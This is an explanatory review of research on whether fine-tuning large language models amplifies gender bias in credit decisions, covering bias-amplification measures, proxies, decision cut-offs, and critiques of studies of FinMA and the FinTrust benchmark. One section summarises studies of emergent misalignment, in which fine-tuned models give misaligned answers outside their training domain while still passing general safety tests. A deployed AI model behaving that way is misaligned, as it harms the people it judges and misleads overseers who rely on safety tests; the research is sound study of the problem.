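Lender A's fine-tuned model has a larger disparity than its training data, but half that of its base model. Lender B's has a smaller disparity than the loan officers' decisions it was trained on, but a much larger one than its base model. Only lender C's model has a larger disparity than both its training data and its base model. A lender choosing between a model and its loan officers needs the comparison with the data, while a developer deciding whether to fine-tune needs the comparison with the base model.

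### How researchers measure amplification

The formal measures began with photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a picture and the gender of the person doing it. They scored how strongly each activity o leaned towards a gender g:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of pictures that show the activity with a person of that gender, and the sum runs over both genders. Women made up 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. The average amplification across all activities, measured for whichever gender was more common in the training pictures of each activity, was 0.050. For activities where one gender made up more than 70 per cent of the training examples, it was 0.072.

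This measure compares a model's predictions with its training data, however unequal the data are. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that a model that predicts an outcome at different rates for men and women counts as amplifying bias only if those rates differ from the rates in its data.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several flaws in Zhao and colleagues' 2017 measure. One that matters a good deal for credit is that the score depends on how many men and women the data contain. In one of their examples, recast here as loans, a lender approves 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women. Men make up 60 per cent of the approvals, so the measure treats approval as a male outcome, although women are twice as likely to get a loan. If a model then refused every man and approved every woman, the measure would record a large reduction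 in bias (−0.6).

Their replacement compares rates within each group:

BiasAmp(A→T) = 1/(|A||T|) × Σ [ yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ) ]

Δ = P(model predicts outcome t | group a) − P(outcome t in the data | group a)

The sum runs over all |A| groups and |T| outcomes, and y is 1 if the group and outcome occur together more often than by chance, and 0 otherwise. The arrow means the measure covers errors in predicting the outcome from a person's group. Wang and Russakovsky separately measure errors in the other direction, such as guessing that a person at a keyboard is a man. A credit model does not predict gender, so only the first direction applies.

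With two genders and one outcome, approval, the formula becomes simple. If the data favour men, it equals

½ × (statistical parity difference of the model − statistical parity difference of the data)

For lender A this is ½ × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.025. If the data favour women, as in the Taiwan credit-card records, where women default less often than men, the sign flips, and a positive value means the model has widened women's advantage. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' work, leaves out the factor of one half and subtracts the gap in the data from the gap in the model's predictions.

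Later work mostly adapts the measure to harder cases. *DPA* (2024) trains a separate predictor to estimate how strongly group and outcome are related, but measures the two directions separately. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) rescales the differences so that chance variation in rare groups does not dominate the result. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends measurement to generated captions, which have no fixed set of outcomes to count. These measures still compare a model with labels or human writing rather than with a base model.

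The choice of baseline can even change the sign of the measured amplification. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. They measured an amplification of 0.137 when they compared the answers with an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when they compared the same answers with US employment statistics.

A credit model can be unfair even if it doesn't amplify bias. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold but a large racial gap in false positive rates. They advise against treating a lack of amplification as fairness in risk prediction, for two reasons that also apply to lending: the labels may carry past prejudice, and the true outcome is unknown when the decision is made.

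### Copying prejudiced labels, with and without gender

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the label recorded in the data. Suppose a lender approved 80 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women with identical finances. If the model can see gender, the predictions that minimise its loss are 0.80 for the men and 0.60 for the women. A model that makes these predictions carries over the lender's prejudice without enlarging or reducing it.

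If the model's inputs don't include gender and nothing else in the application reveals it, its best prediction is 0.70 for everyone. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the predictions of a model trained on biased labels did not depend on the protected characteristic when the model used only features unrelated to that characteristic. Prejudice in the labels can make predictions differ by gender only if the model has access to gender or to proxies for it.

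How much of the disparity a model reproduces depends on how well the proxy reveals gender. Suppose this lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and some feature appears in 70 of the women's applications and 30 of the men's but is otherwise unrelated to approval. Among the 100 applicants with the feature, the lender approved 42 women and 24 men, or 66 per cent. Among the other 100, it approved 18 women and 56 men, or 74 per cent. A model that sees only this feature will predict an approval probability of 0.66 for applicants who have it and 0.74 for those who don't, which averages 0.684 for women and 0.716 for men. The gap is 3.2 percentage points in the model's predictions, compared with 20 in the lender's decisions. If the feature appeared in 90 of the women's applications and 10 of the men's, the model's gap would be 12.8 points.

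Deleting gender reduces this kind of carry-over, but less so for a model that is better at inferring gender. A language model may well be better at this than an ordinary scoring model, because it can read free text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that removing gendered terms did not fix Amazon's hiring tool, because the model used other proxies.

Borrowers' own descriptions of their loans could give a credit model clues to their gender. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024), in *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to predict default from 119,101 descriptions that borrowers wrote for Lending Club, a US lending platform. They froze all but BERT's last layer and added new layers that turned its output into a risk score between 0 and 1. The score was a weak predictor by itself, with a balanced accuracy of 54.4 per cent, where guessing would give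 50. But adding it to a model that already used income, debts, credit score and other variables raised the area under the curve from 0.658 to 0.664, and the score became the third most influential variable.

The risk score that Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo's fine-tuned model gives to loan descriptions seems to reflect how people write as well as what they write about. Shorter descriptions tended to get higher scores, and those with the highest scores often contained spelling and grammatical errors, although four of the five highest-scored borrowers repaid. The score may therefore penalise people writing in a second language. Some descriptions also reveal the writer's family situation, such as one from a borrower who wanted a pool to enjoy with his wife and children and another from someone who needed furniture after a divorce. The dataset had no gender variable and Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo did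 not test for a gender gap, though they warn that the score could introduce one. Their study shows that a fine-tuned model can extract personal information from loan descriptions. A model would have to do this to use the descriptions as a proxy for gender, but the study does not establish that this one did.

### How a cut-off can widen a gap

A lender has to turn a score into a decision, and this step can enlarge a disparity even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a model predicts each applicant's probability of repaying. The scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, and average 0.70 for men and 0.60 for women. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.65. The cut-off lies half a standard deviation below the men's mean and half a standard deviation above the women's, so the approval rates are

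men: P(score > 0.65) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69 per cent

women: P(score > 0.65) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31 per cent

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. A 10-point gap in the average score has become a 38-point gap in approvals. If the scores are calibrated, 70 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women in the data repaid, and the model amplifies the gap in its training data although it has made no systematic error about either group.

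The size of the effect depends on the cut-off and on the spread of the scores:

| Cut-off | Standard deviation | Men approved | Women approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 98% | 84% | 14 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 84% | 16% | 68 |

Fine-tuning can therefore change the approval gap without changing what the model has learned about gender. If it raised every score by 0.15 and the cut-off stayed at 0.65, the effect would be the same as lowering the cut-off to 0.50, and the gap would fall from 38 points to 14. If it pulled each group's scores closer to that group's average, the gap would grow.

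Many tests of language models take whichever permitted answer is more probable, which sets a cut-off of 0.5 when the answers are "yes" and "no". This cut-off can remove or enlarge a 20-point prejudice in the labels. The lender in the earlier example approved 80 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women with the same finances. A model that learned these rates perfectly would give "yes" a probability above 0.5 for everybody and approve them all, so the gap would vanish. If the lender had approved 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the model would approve every man and no women, a gap of 100 points.

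Wang and Russakovsky found a similar effect in real predictions. The image model in the 2017 work labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, when 71.2 per cent were. Adjusting the threshold until the proportions matched cut the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while Zhao and colleagues' debiasing method only reduced it to 0.021.

### Learning mainly from the larger group

Training adds up the loss over all records, so a group with few records has little influence on the weights. Suppose having savings raises the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points among men and makes no difference among women, and men supply 90 per cent of the records. If men and women are equally likely to have savings, a simple model with one weight for savings will estimate the difference at about 18 points for everyone. It will then rank women without savings well below women with savings, although both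 repay equally often. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for women, but this would lower the total loss only slightly.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that, under their assumptions about imbalance, the model that best fits all the data lies close to one that fits only the majority, and that training tends to reach the majority's pattern first. They also derived a minimum for how much further training the model needs to learn the minority's features. A short fine-tuning run could therefore leave a larger disparity than a long one. Their experiments used tables and images, so the result may not carry over in the same form to language models, which have already learned a great deal before fine-tuning.

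Some evidence suggests that group size affects amplification in practice. Wang and Russakovsky trained models to judge from photographs of celebrities whether someone was young or had a big nose. Changing the ratio of majority to minority pictures produced clear differences in amplification, but the differences between three model designs were too small to distinguish from variation across five training runs. If random variation between runs can be this large, one fine-tuned copy of a credit model cannot show much about fine-tuning in general. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no error bars for a fairness measure.

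Women are the larger group in the Taiwan records, at about 60 per cent, so the same theory predicts that a model trained on those records would fit men less well. Poor fit does not necessarily lead to more refusals, because a model can overestimate a group's creditworthiness as easily as underestimate it.

### Losing earlier fairness training

Developers of chat models often train them to avoid stereotypes. Fine-tuning changes the same weights and may undo some of that training, even if the new data contain nothing prejudiced.

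Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, ran the largest test of this. They fine-tuned copies of four open chat models on ordinary, carefully filtered conversations. After discarding the copies that had broken down, they gave the remaining 235 multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one example, a boy and a girl stay after class to talk to their maths teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown".

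Fairness got worse overall. In the worst-affected quarter of the copies, accuracy on questions without enough information to answer them fell by at least 13 percentage points. Accuracy on these questions fell significantly in nearly all of the nine categories, which include gender identity, but the largest drops were for sexual orientation and nationality. Lower accuracy means that a model guesses more often, and the guesses need not all follow the stereotype. But the measured bias also grew on questions that did supply the answer.

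The fine-tuning method made a considerable difference. Techniques that freeze the model's weights and train an artificial prompt instead gave the worst results. LoRA, the method used for CALM and FinGPT, did less damage. The base model mattered too. Llama 3 lost a lot of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model of Fin-R1, was the most resilient. That is mildly reassuring about Fin-R1, although its training used more data and added reinforcement learning. Fairness also declined when Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 copies on programming tasks, so the effect is not limited to conversation.

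A model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field can start giving bad answers in others, an effect called "emergent misalignment". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that subtly incorrect advice caused this slightly more than obviously incorrect advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model tuned on harmful financial data gave misaligned answers to questions outside finance 34.5 per cent of the time (464 of 1,344 answers), more often than models tuned on harmful medical or sports data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used 6,000 financial questions with risky advice, such as putting emergency savings into volatile assets, and tested for misalignment with 56 open-ended questions.

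An overall rate of misaligned answers counts every kind of bad answer, so it does not show whether the attitudes to women in a model's answers changed. Loan records also do not contain bad advice. These experiments make it plausible that financial fine-tuning could affect unrelated behaviour, but they are weak evidence about gender bias in credit decisions.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 acceptable questions and answers about matters such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then tested the models with 1,000 questions about gender equality among people. Between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent of the answers were misaligned before fine-tuning, and between 29.2 and 51.1 per cent were misaligned afterwards. On a general misalignment test, the same models stayed below 2 per cent.

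Bakman and colleagues attributed the effect to the model representing the questions about people much like the questions about animals, so that fine-tuning shifted both in the same direction. Financial text contains possible counterparts to the animal questions, such as actuarial tables in which sex legitimately predicts life expectancy. But Bakman and colleagues did not test finance, and they deliberately wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. In their privacy experiment, rewording the questions weakened the effect but did not remove it. The most useful finding for a credit developer may be that a model can do well on a general safety test even when its treatment of women has changed severely.

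### How repayment records could correct a stereotype

The mechanism that copies prejudice from approval labels can also remove it when the labels record what borrowers actually did. Suppose a base model has absorbed from general text the idea that women manage money badly, and gives women an average repayment probability of 0.70. In the Taiwan records, 79.2 per cent of the women paid. If the model gives every woman the same probability, its average loss on them is

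−(0.792 × ln 0.70 + 0.208 × ln 0.30) ≈ 0.533

At a probability of 0.792, the loss would be about 0.511. Training therefore tends to raise women's scores until they match the records. Since only 75.8 per cent of the men paid, a model that learned both rates would rate women as the safer group, reversing the stereotype.

This argument is as sound as the argument that prejudiced labels produce prejudiced models, because both rest on the same mathematics. It also fits Coots and colleagues' finding that adding gender to ordinary credit models corrected an overestimate of women's risk. But the correction only works if the model has access to gender or a good proxy for it, and if the records include enough women. The labels also cover only people who got a loan. And if women in the records did repay less often, perhaps because they got worse terms, accurate training would preserve that difference.

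### Does bias in the base model survive fine-tuning?

The correction works only if the new data outweigh what the model learned earlier. The bias transfer hypothesis is the opposite idea, that stereotypes in a pretrained model pass through fine-tuning into its later decisions.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether bias in a pre-trained model carries over after fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. In one task, the model had to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues debiased the model, added random noise to it, or replaced it with an untrained copy. None of these changes made much difference to the disparity after fine-tuning. The model still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from men's biographies as from women's, even when debiasing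 had weakened the original stereotype.

The fine-tuning data explained much more than the base model's bias did. A 10 per cent increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent increase in women's true positive rate relative to men's. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent. This suggests that fine-tuning can overwrite much of what a model learned before, which could either reduce or increase bias.

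Pretraining still had some influence in a second task, identifying toxic comments. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned a group such as gay people from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model continued to treat the word "gay" as toxic, while a model without pretraining did not. Fine-tuning seems to correct an association only if the new data include examples relevant to it.

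Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated these tests on BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They also found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the base model, and that balancing the number of men's and women's biographies did not help. But when they deleted the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she", the gap shrank for every occupation, which is direct evidence that proxies had contributed to the disparity. This method would be harder to apply to credit data, because a proxy such as part-time work may also help to predict repayment.

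Some studies found a larger role for the base model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that an extra round of fine-tuning to debias a model can reduce its bias even after it is fine-tuned again on another task. The base model's bias also matters more when developers adapt the model by prompting alone. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found that the bias of pre-trained Mistral, Falcon and Llama models was highly correlated with their bias when prompted to match a pronoun to one of two occupations. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found a correlation for gender of 0.94 or higher, and no prompt-based remedy they tried consistently reduced the transfer.

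Steed and colleagues' result is relevant to the finance-tuned model CALM, which trained on some loan records, though far fewer than the 400,000 biographies in that study. FinMA, also finance-tuned, had to judge credit from a prompt alone, so it is closer to the prompted models, and its base model's stereotypes are more likely to have survived fine-tuning.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all produce the same gap in approvals, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

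| Explanation | Change in the experiment | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced labels | Train one copy on approvals and another on repayments | The approval-trained copy has a gap close to the lender's own |
| Proxies | Delete gender, then delete the words and features that reveal it | The gap survives the first deletion and shrinks after the second |
| Cut-off | Keep the weights fixed and move the cut-off | Approval gaps change while the scores stay the same |
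| Too few women | Add women's records with the same mix of outcomes | Errors about women fall, whichever direction they were in |
| Lost fairness training | Fine-tune a chat model on financial text without any applicants | A counterfactual swap has a larger effect than in the base model |
| Evidence replaces stereotypes | Add repayment records in which women do as well as men | The effect of a counterfactual swap shrinks as records accumulate |

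Two of these effects can cancel out. A model might lose some of the effect of its fairness training while training on repayment records corrects a stereotype about women, leaving the approval gap unchanged. An experiment that measured only the gap before and after fine-tuning would miss both effects.

FinMA was not trained on credit labels, so it could not have learned a gender gap from them. Fine-tuning also had little fairness training to undo, because Meta had not given the first LLaMA the safety training it later gave Llama2-chat. If FinMA does have a larger gender gap than LLaMA, the likelier causes are new associations from financial text or a general shift in its scores relative to the cut-off. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the same applicants, before turning them into decisions, would help distinguish these causes.

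## Comparisons of finance-tuned models with general models

Azime and colleagues compared the finance-tuned model FinMA with general models from Meta and Google that are newer than FinMA's base model, the first LLaMA. They concluded that financial fine-tuning may amplify gender bias. Hu and colleagues compared other finance-tuned models with general ones in their FinTrust benchmark and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Neither team compared a finance-tuned model with its own base, which would show whether fine-tuning widened the model's gender gap.

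### Ten models and three sets of loan records

Azime and colleagues tested two variants of FinMA, both with 7 billion parameters, and eight general models. The general models were LLaMA-3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (9 and 27 billion), with and without instruction tuning at each size.

For each dataset, the researchers set aside 20 per cent of the records as a test set, with the same proportions of men and women as the rest. They used the other 80 per cent to provide examples for few-shot prompts and to train a logistic regression, a statistical model that served as a benchmark. They measured accuracy with the weighted F1 score. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The weighted score is the average of the two F1 scores, weighted by how common each answer is in the data.

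With zero-shot prompts and the JSON format, most of the language models failed to beat a baseline that gives everyone the same answer on this measure, and none beat the logistic regression. The gender gaps under the same conditions are below, where SP is the statistical parity difference, EO is the equal opportunity difference, and positive numbers mean that women do worse.

| Model | EO, Germany | EO, Ghana | EO, US | SP, Germany | SP, Ghana | SP, US |
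|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B-NLP | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-3-70B (base) | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
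| Gemma-2-9b (base) | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-27b (base) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Random answers | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

FinMA-7B-full has the largest gaps of any language model on the German data and the largest equal opportunity difference on the Ghanaian data. These results are the main evidence for the claim about amplifying historical gender bias. Azime and colleagues also report that the finance-tuned models stood out on these two datasets when they serialized the applications in other formats, so the result is not specific to JSON.

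The rest of the table fits the claim less well. On the US data, neither FinMA variant has a gap, and the largest gap, 0.17, is that of Gemma-2-27b-it, a general model. On the Ghanaian data, FinMA-7B-full's gap of 0.06 is only 0.01 larger than logistic regression's. The table also includes a second finance-tuned model, FinMA-7B-NLP, although Azime and colleagues describe FinMA-7B-full as the only one in the study. FinMA-7B-NLP's gap is about half of FinMA-7B-full's on the German data and almost zero on the Ghanaian data.

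### How much of the German gap could be chance?

The German test set contains 200 people, of whom about 62 have the label "female" and 138 "male". (These labels are unreliable, because the old code list counts some single men as women.) At the repayment rates in the full dataset, about 40 of the women and 100 of the men are good credits. If a model approves about half of each group, the standard error of the equal opportunity difference is

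√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.094

FinMA-7B-full's gap of 0.16 is 1.7 standard errors from zero, with a 95 per cent interval of about −0.02 to 0.34. If the model had approved six more of the 40 creditworthy women, the gap would have almost closed. For statistical parity, the same calculation with 62 women and 138 men gives a standard error of 0.076 and an interval of −0.02 to 0.28.

These intervals depend on the approval rate, which Azime and colleagues do not report. An approval rate of one half gives the largest possible standard error. If FinMA approved 80 per cent of the creditworthy applicants, the standard error would be 0.075 and the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.31, which just excludes zero. Averaging over three prompts may also reduce the error, but not by much if the prompts produce similar answers, because all three use the same 200 people.

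FinMA's gap also attracted attention because it was the largest of ten. If ten models had no real gender gap and their errors were independent, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that at least one would show a gap of 1.7 standard errors or more in either direction. The chance is lower in this study because the models judged the same people and some barely distinguished between applicants. Still, a gap of this size would be mildly surprising in one model chosen in advance, but is much less surprising as the largest of ten.

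It is even harder to establish that FinMA is more biased than general models, because that claim depends on the difference between two gender gaps. On the German data, the equal opportunity difference is 0.16 for FinMA-7B-full and 0.06 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the general instruction-tuned model closest to it in size. If the two models' errors were independent and both approved about half the applicants, the standard error of that 0.10 difference would be about 0.13.

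The US data includes even fewer women. If the test set is a fifth of the 614-row Kaggle file, it has about 22 women, 15 of them with an approval label. The standard error is then about 0.14, so Gemma-2-27b-it's gap of 0.17 is weak evidence of bias in that model too.

Another problem is in the row for random answers. A model that answers at random has no real gender gap, but its equal opportunity difference on the German data is 0.38, more than twice FinMA's. Sampling error alone can't easily explain this, because 0.38 is four standard errors from zero, and answering by fair coin flips would produce a gap that large only about once in 20,000 attempts. On the US data, the random baseline's gap is 0.35, about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Azime and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so these may be unlucky draws, but it seems more likely that they computed the gaps on fewer people than the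 test sets should contain, or that the calculation has an error. Either problem could also affect the other rows.

### Models that give everyone the same answer

In nine of the thirty combinations of language model and dataset, both gaps are exactly 0.00. Three of these combinations involve LLaMA-3-8B, and another two are the two FinMA variants on the US data. Azime and colleagues write that the models frequently defaulted "to uniform approval or denial", which necessarily makes both gaps zero. They still describe LLaMA-3-8B as having no disparity on the German data and contrast it with FinMA.

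If LLaMA-3-8B approved everyone, its measured gender gap would be zero, and this comparison would be weak evidence about gender bias. Fine-tuning a model to use income and credit history could raise that gap even if the model learned nothing about gender.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), the pre-trained version of Gemma-3-12B, a general model, approved every mortgage application, however low the credit score, whereas the instruction-tuned version approved more applicants as their scores rose. The study found similar approval rates for applicants with names associated with Black and White Americans. If it had found a gap in the tuned version, comparing the two versions would have made instruction tuning look harmful, even though the pre-trained version was useless for lending.

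FinMA itself seems to have given uniform answers in other tests on the German data. *FinBen* (2024), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports the same Matthews correlation as FinMA's developers had, 0.00, and an F1 score of 0.17. A model that calls every applicant a bad credit gets a weighted F1 of 0.17 if 34 per cent of them are:

0.34 × (2 × 0.34 × 1) / (0.34 + 1) ≈ 0.17

The best of the twelve language models in that comparison had a correlation of only 0.05. *FinBen* attributes such low scores to models following instructions poorly and putting every case in one class.

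The same model, given records from the same dataset, apparently refused everyone in one test and showed a 13-point gender gap in approvals in another. The two tests used different prompts and different methods of reading the answers, and Azime and colleagues found that results varied much more with the wording of the prompt on the German data than on the other two datasets. Their figure of 0.13 is an average over three prompts. It could come from gaps of 0.39, 0 and 0 or from three gaps of 0.13, but only the second pattern would suggest a stable tendency in the model. A result for each prompt, along with the approval rate, would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

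### The missing base model and the missing history

FinMA and LLaMA-3 differ in much more than financial training. LLaMA-3 is a later generation of model with different training data and instruction tuning, any of which could affect how a model judges a credit application. Azime and colleagues included the base versions of LLaMA-3 and Gemma-2 to study instruction tuning, but they did not have the same model with and without financial fine-tuning.

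Feng and colleagues tested FinMA and the first LLaMA on the German data and report accuracies of 0.170 and 0.660 respectively, but they do not break the results down by gender. If 66 per cent of the test records were good credits, a model could match LLaMA's score by answering "good" every time, so LLaMA may have done that. Answering "bad" every time would score 0.34 on such a test. FinMA's lower accuracy suggests that many of its replies were neither "good" nor "bad", or that the figure is really its F1 score of 0.17. A useful gender comparison between these two models would probably have needed a different prompt.

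The two FinMA variants share a base model, but the full variant was also trained on stock price movements. Its gender gap on the German data is larger (0.16 against 0.07). If fine-tuning caused this difference, then learning to predict share prices would have made the model less favourable to female borrowers. This is possible, since extra training can shift a model's scores relative to the cut-off, but stock price data seems an unlikely source of historical gender bias. Chance seems at least as good an explanation.

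Azime and colleagues did not measure the historical disparity in any of the three datasets, so they had no baseline for judging whether a model amplified it. The repayment labels in the German data provide one. In those labels, 72.3 per cent of the "men" and 64.8 per cent of the "women" were good credits, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. FinMA-7B-full's approval gap of 13 points is 5.5 points larger, and FinMA-7B-NLP's is slightly smaller than the gap in the labels. The standard error on FinMA's gap is up to 7.6 points, so the data do not show that either variant amplified the disparity. The gap in the labels reflects repayment, so it is not necessarily a product of discrimination.

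The logistic regression is the only model in the table that was trained on these loan records, and on the German data it slightly favoured women (−0.03 and −0.08). If the records contained a strong bias against women, a model trained on them would probably show it. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that FinMA amplified a bias in the records.

Azime and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of an application influenced the models by replacing pieces of text with alternatives from the test set. They describe the results as inconclusive, and they could not apply the software to the finance-tuned models. In the general models, the US decisions depended heavily on the loan's identification number, which is unrelated to creditworthiness. The researchers did not run a counterfactual swap, which would change only the applicant's gender, so the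 study does not show whether FinMA reacted to the word "female" or to other differences between the two groups.

### How formats and examples changed the results

Azime and colleagues say they compared six serialization formats, although they list seven. The GReaT and LIFT formats tended to produce higher F1 scores and larger gender disparities, but no format was best for every model and dataset. On the Ghanaian data, Gemma-2-9b-it did best with GReaT and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with LIFT, while the FinMA variants gave the best results on the German data with lists and short sentences. FinMA's gender gap also depended on the format and the country.

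In the few-shot tests, the prompt included two, four, six or eight solved applications, split equally between men and women. These examples raised F1 by between 4.9 and 59.6 per cent relative to zero-shot prompts, and most of the gain came from the first two. Their effect on fairness was mixed. With eight examples, the equal opportunity difference exceeded 0.10 for some formats on the Ghanaian data. The US results were more sensitive to the examples, and fairness got worse in several models.

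Part of this may again occur because the model no longer gives every applicant the same answer, and a gap can appear once it distinguishes between applicants. The choice of examples could also create a gap. Azime and colleagues balanced the examples by gender but do not describe balancing them by outcome. If a prompt contained two examples, a man who repaid and a woman who defaulted, gender would perfectly predict the outcome in those examples.

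The examples in a prompt can alone produce differences of 0.10, which are comparable to the differences between FinMA and the general models on the German data. Testing FinMA with one prompt and LLaMA-3 with another could therefore easily make an effect of the prompt look like an effect of financial fine-tuning. Azime and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same prompts, but a prompt that suits one model may still make another give uniform answers.

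### Finance-tuned models in FinTrust

Hu and colleagues tested eleven models on 1,000 credit profiles based on the German data. They asked each model whether the customer was likely to default, then changed the customer's age, gender or race and checked whether the answer changed. A model did well if its answer was correct and stayed the same. This test is closer to a counterfactual swap than Azime and colleagues' comparison of men and women, so differences between the two groups' finances cannot produce the result.

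The finance-tuned models were Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, both built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and XuanYuan-FinX1, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. The last two columns of the table give each model's overall accuracy and stability, which are sums of Hu and colleagues' categories. The bottom row gives the scores of a model that always answers that the customer will not default.

| Model | Correct and stable | All correct | All stable |
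|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 (finance) | 63.9% | 68.7% | 91.0% |
| DianJin-R1 (finance) | 60.3% | 69.8% | 82.6% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 (finance) | 12.1% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39.1% | 49.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.3% | 48.5% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0% | 49.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 49.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
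| Qwen3 | 13.6% | 45.3% | 33.8% |
| Llama 4 | 2.5% | 52.9% | 4.7% |
| Always "no default" | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 have by far the highest scores. Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models "typically perform more fairly than other models", probably because of extra alignment in the later stages of training. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that financial fine-tuning generally makes credit decisions less fair.

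XuanYuan-FinX1 does not fit that conclusion. Its answers changed for 69 per cent of the profiles, and only Llama 4 was less stable. The two successful models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, are both based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their success may owe more to that model than to financial fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues name the base models but did not test them. They suggest that reasoning before answering makes models pay too much attention to personal details, but they classify Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 as reasoning models too.

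Uniform answers also make these results hard to interpret. A model that always predicted "no default" would be correct and stable in 70 per cent of cases, better than every model in the test. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 were right about as often, in 69 and 70 per cent of cases. Some of their answers changed, so they did not always predict "no default", but they may have done so for nearly everyone. The share of "yes" answers from each model would show whether they did. Without it, Fin-R1's 91 per cent stability could mean that gender has little effect on its answers or that most of the application has little effect.

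Some of the instability may also be random. Hu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0.8 for the models that allow it. Suppose a model answers "no" to a certain profile nine times out of ten. If someone asks it twice without changing anything, the two answers will differ

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent

of the time. Testing each profile several times would separate this noise from a reaction to gender. As it stands, a model that is confident about everyone will look fairer than one that is unsure, whatever either has learned about women.

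The results also combine age, gender and race, so Fin-R1's stability when only gender changes could be higher or lower than 91 per cent. German Credit has no field for race, so Hu and colleagues must have added one to the profiles. The scores don't show the direction of the changes, so they could not reveal a consistent bias against women.

Training overlap probably does not explain Fin-R1's score on German Credit, because a model that had memorised the labels should have been right more than 69 per cent of the time. Some overlap is possible, since the dataset has been public for decades, and Hu and colleagues suspect that Fin-R1's training data overlaps with another part of their benchmark, on investment advice.

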